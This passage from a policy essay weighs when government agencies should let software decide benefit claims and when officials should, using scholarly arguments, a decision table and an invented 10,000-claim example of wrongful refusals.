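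Huq considers other grounds for the right, including people's interest in taking part and in receiving reasons, and finds that none justifies it in general. He doubts that a human decision always respects people more. In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), Coglianese endorses most of Huq's article and quotes Huq's remark that it can be humiliating to face an official who "rapidly, perhaps summarily, ranks you". Huq suspects that the demand for human review may be little more than an aesthetic preference, which our children may not share. This is an inadequate answer to people who think a democracy should not let machines judge its citizens, because a change in taste would not prove them wrong.

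Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that respects due process, privacy and equality, instead of a right to a human decision. Regulators would enforce it mainly by auditing the software. Psyche explains the preference for audits over individual appeals with the example of the International Baccalaureate, which cancelled its final exams in 2020 and estimated the grades of 175,000 students from coursework and past data. If richer families appeal more often, including against low grades that are correct, appeals could add mistakes and widen the gap between rich and poor students. A student with a wrong grade and no parent confident enough to appeal would keep that grade.

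An audit of Taylor's background check might lead to repairs that help other people, but it would not get Taylor housing this month. Huq is right that work on her file takes time away from work on the system, but the two tasks also help each other, because auditors can use her complaint to decide where to look.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Huq himself says that agencies should not use machines where there is nothing suitable to predict, or where a decision involves "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments". Deciding whether someone had "good cause" plausibly involves such judgments. Huq was writing about predictive models, and a defender of automation could reply that language models can now discuss moral reasons at length. That answers the worry that software cannot read the claim, but leaves open whether an agency should delegate a moral judgement that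 nobody can easily check.

### Software for routine claims, people for the others

If Huq would keep machines out of moral judgements, and his opponents care most about those judgements, it is natural to divide the work between people and machines. In another essay, *Empathy in an Automated State*, published in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese imagines officials becoming "empathy workers" once automation has freed them from drudgery. *AllotNet* (2026), a design for allocating humanitarian aid, divides decisions by outcome. Its software may put households in a queue for human review, but "it may not reject anyone on its own". The reason given is that technology can change quickly where a mistake means a wasted trip, but should change slowly where a mistake means someone loses their aid.

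The principle is sensible, but the paper validates its model on an invented population, so it cannot show how aid workers would use the queue. The queue can also leave people without aid even though no one decided to reject them. If the aid runs out after 500 households, the family the software ranked 501st gets nothing, so human reviewers would have to look below the cut-off as well as above it.

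Solove and Matsumi are also sceptical of dividing the work between software and people. They expect attention to drift towards the part software handles and away from the moral questions left to people. An agency can reduce that risk by deciding in advance what counts as routine.

### Questions about each decision

Green proposes that agencies explain why an algorithm suits a decision. That explanation should start with whether the outcome depends on an open standard. The wording of the law is only a rough guide to this. Whether two people "live together as a couple" sounds like a question of fact but can take a lot of judgement. Conversely, Huq notes that thousands of decisions under a standard may settle into predictable sub-rules. If officials have always accepted a parent's death in the week of a deadline as good cause for missing it, a program can accept it too.

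The agency also needs to know whether the person's own account would change the result. Huq thinks it often can't, because a fixed rule makes unexpected reasons irrelevant. But an account can also correct the facts, as it would have for the Robodebt claimant who lost her job halfway through the year. An agency could measure how often accounts change results by phoning 500 people whom its software was about to refuse. If two results change, the calls are probably a poor use of officials' time, but if 60 change, the agency should not refuse people without calling them.

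Whether to delegate a decision also depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. An agency can easily correct a wrong weekly rate in the next payment, but if it wrongly refuses a claim and the claimant is evicted, back pay does not return her flat. The agency can sometimes make an error less serious by paying people while it considers their claims, but they end up in debt if it later asks for the money back.

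The fourth question is whether the available human would use empathy well. The software has to be compared with the official who would actually get the file, given his workload and powers, not with an ideal caseworker. The agency could give officials and the software the same past claims and have a panel with the full facts check both sets of decisions. If officials do no better on the open standards, the agency should look at their working conditions before concluding that the software should take over. Someone who believes the state owes claimants a human hearing regardless of the result will want one even if officials do worse.

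Delay matters too, because a person without money experiences a wait as a temporary refusal. If 6,000 people with undisputed claims each wait eight weeks for an official, their waits total more than 900 years. But an agency should not assume that claimants will accept any faster system. In the British experiment by Dong and colleagues, the trade-offs that made people most averse to the program were also those they thought would most reduce their trust in the government. The correlation was 0.77 among claimants and 0.84 among others.

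The table gives rough answers for four decisions.

| Decision | Open standard? | Could the person's account change it? | If it is wrong | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly rate of an allowance | No | Rarely | Easy to correct | Software |
| Debt based on an employer's figures | No | Yes, by correcting the facts | Distress and lost savings | Software calculates, and an official contacts the person before demanding money |
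| Late claim for carer's allowance | Yes | Yes | Months without the money | An official |
| More home care for a fast-moving disease | Partly | Yes, with medical evidence | Sometimes beyond repair | An assessor with clinical knowledge |

The answers can conflict. An emergency payment may depend on an open standard but be useless after a week. In that case, the agency could let software pay plausible claims at once and have an official consider doubtful ones the same day.

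### Ten thousand claims

An invented example shows how much can depend on which decisions an agency delegates. An agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 6,000 are clear grants that both officials and software get right every time. Another 3,000 look like refusals under a fixed rule, such as an income limit, but some of these claimants are entitled to the money and look ineligible only because their file contains a mistake. The last 1,000 depend on whether there was "good cause".

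Officials wrongly refuse 8 per cent of the claims in each of the last two groups. The software wrongly refuses only 2 per cent of claims in the rule-bound group, because it does not misread dates or make arithmetic errors, but it wrongly refuses 20 per cent of those in the "good cause" group.

| Who decides | Wrongful refusals, rule-bound | Wrongful refusals, "good cause" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
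| Officials decide everything | 240 | 80 | 320 |
| Software decides everything | 60 | 200 | 260 |
| Officials decide only "good cause" | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| The same, but 100 "good cause" claims go to software by mistake | 60 | 92 | 152 |

Tested on the whole workload, the software would make fewer mistakes than the staff, 2.6 per cent against 3.2 per cent. If a manager automated everything on that evidence, wrongful refusals of people like the late-claiming carer would rise from 80 to 200. This rise doesn't show in the average because rule-bound claims are three times as common as claims like the carer's.

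The average also depends on who applies. If more than about 1,330 of the 4,000 difficult claims depended on good cause, the software would make more mistakes overall than the officials, even though neither's accuracy on each type of claim had changed. A program that did well in one district could therefore do badly in another where more people have complicated lives.

Dividing the work cuts the mistakes to 140, and it helps even if the sorting is imperfect. Every 100 misrouted claims add 12 wrongful refusals, so misrouting 100 would raise the total to 152. If the sorting missed every "good cause" claim, the total would be 260, the same as with the software alone.

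This probably understates the harm from bad sorting, because the misrouted claims would not be a random sample. A sorting program is likely to misroute claims from people who explained themselves badly, and the software that decides those claims may well miss the same details the sorting program missed. If it wrongly refused 60 of the 100 misrouted claims instead of 20, the total would be 192.

The agency can also use these figures to decide who should handle a claim that might belong in either group. An official has an 8 per cent chance of wrongly refusing it either way. The software has a 2 per cent chance if the claim is rule-bound and a 20 per cent chance if it depends on good cause, which averages 8 per cent when there is a one in three chance that the claim depends on good cause. Above that threshold, an official is the safer choice. The agency should therefore refer many claims to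 officials that will turn out to be rule-bound, and an auditor who counted those referrals as sorting errors would push the agency towards more wrongful refusals.

All the rates are made up, and an agency would have to measure its own. The example also leaves out wrongful grants, so by its standard a program that approved every claim would make no errors.

### Who refuses, who asks and who argues

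Suppose the agency lets software approve claims but requires an official for every refusal. If the software may approve only the 6,000 clear grants, officials decide the other 4,000 and wrongly refuse 320, the same number as when they decided everything. The clear grants are approved faster, but the rule, which is meant to protect people, leads to 180 more wrongful refusals than dividing the work by type of claim. This is because it gives officials the rule-bound work that they do badly.

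The agency could instead let the software approve any claim it finds valid and send officials only those it would refuse. A valid claim is then refused only if the software and the official both get it wrong. At most 140 valid claims would be refused, and probably fewer, as long as the officials judge each claim as they would have without the software. If they merely confirm what it proposes, the total is 260. The officials will know that the software turned down every claim they see, so the agency might mix in some that the software would have approved.

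This arrangement loses more money to mistaken approvals, since nobody checks the claims that the software accepts. Huq objects to reviewing only refusals partly because money paid to someone who is not entitled to it may reduce the support available to a needier person. This objection is weaker in a scheme that pays everyone who qualifies.

Referral on request is cheaper. The software decides every claim, and anyone it refuses can ask for an official. If 40 per cent of the 260 people it wrongly refuses ask, and officials correct nine in ten of those cases, about 166 wrongful refusals remain. If only one in ten asks, about 237 remain. The people who ask may be those best able to look after themselves, as with the exam grades. An agency could make asking easier by treating any explanation in the box for reasons as a request. The woman's one line would then send her claim to an official before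 the software could refuse it, even if she didn't know she had a right to ask.

Software could also help make the claimant's case. For the late claim, a language model could search the agency's records for anything in her favour, find the form she opened in the second month and left unfinished, and suggest that the official ask her why she stopped. It would then set out the best honest case for good cause, with a link to each piece of evidence, and the official would decide. This would most help people who write badly or do not know what the law counts as good cause, and it would reduce the advantage of claimants who can pay for advice or use a chatbot themselves.

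Such a system needs little empathy, because it only has to point out facts that an understanding official would want to know. Its main weakness is that it can make a case for anybody. If every forgetful claimant's file comes with a page of excuses, officials will soon stop reading those pages, including the woman's. The software should therefore be able to report that it found nothing. The agency using it would also have to pay the claims, so claimants have reason to ask whether the software searched as thoroughly as an independent adviser would. The agency could test this by planting helpful evidence in old files and counting how often the software found it.

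### More time for hard cases, or fewer staff

Each of these designs, except full automation, depends on officials having time for the claims that reach them. Coglianese hopes that automation will free up that time, but his Regulatory Review essay on "empathy workers" includes no data to support this. A finance ministry may instead use the savings to employ fewer officials.

Suppose officials in the invented agency spend 20 minutes on each claim, or about 3,300 hours on all 10,000. If they decide only the 1,000 "good cause" claims at the same speed, the agency can cut nine-tenths of those hours, but each claimant gets no more attention than before. If it cuts only three-quarters of the hours, officials can spend 50 minutes on each of these claims, which is long enough to read the log and make a phone call.

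The quality of the decisions may depend on that choice. If the extra time reduced officials' wrongful refusals from 8 to 5 per cent of "good cause" claims, the total would fall from 140 to 110. If the agency cut so deeply that hurried officials refused as many valid claims as the software would, the total would rise to 260, and the agency would be paying officials for no benefit.

According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), Nevada's employment department intended to have AI draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and other evidence. At least one human referee would review each draft and sign it if they agreed. The department aimed to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

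The target doesn't show how referees would work in practice, and some of the three hours was presumably spent typing. But nobody can read a long transcript closely in five minutes, so a referee would have to rely on the software's account of what the claimant said. A referee who disagreed would revise the document, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. This process is a good way to find faults in the software, and is the sort of systematic check Huq wants, but it also makes disagreeing more work than signing.

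If an agency plans to give hard cases the time that software saves, it can commit to this before buying the software. It could set a minimum number of hours that officials must spend on every 100 "good cause" claims, and publish the actual hours alongside the number of refusals. A minimum for each claim would work less well, because officials would have to spend longer than they needed on easy cases. With a shared minimum, an official could accept an obvious case in five minutes and spend an hour finding out why another claimant had stopped halfway through a form.
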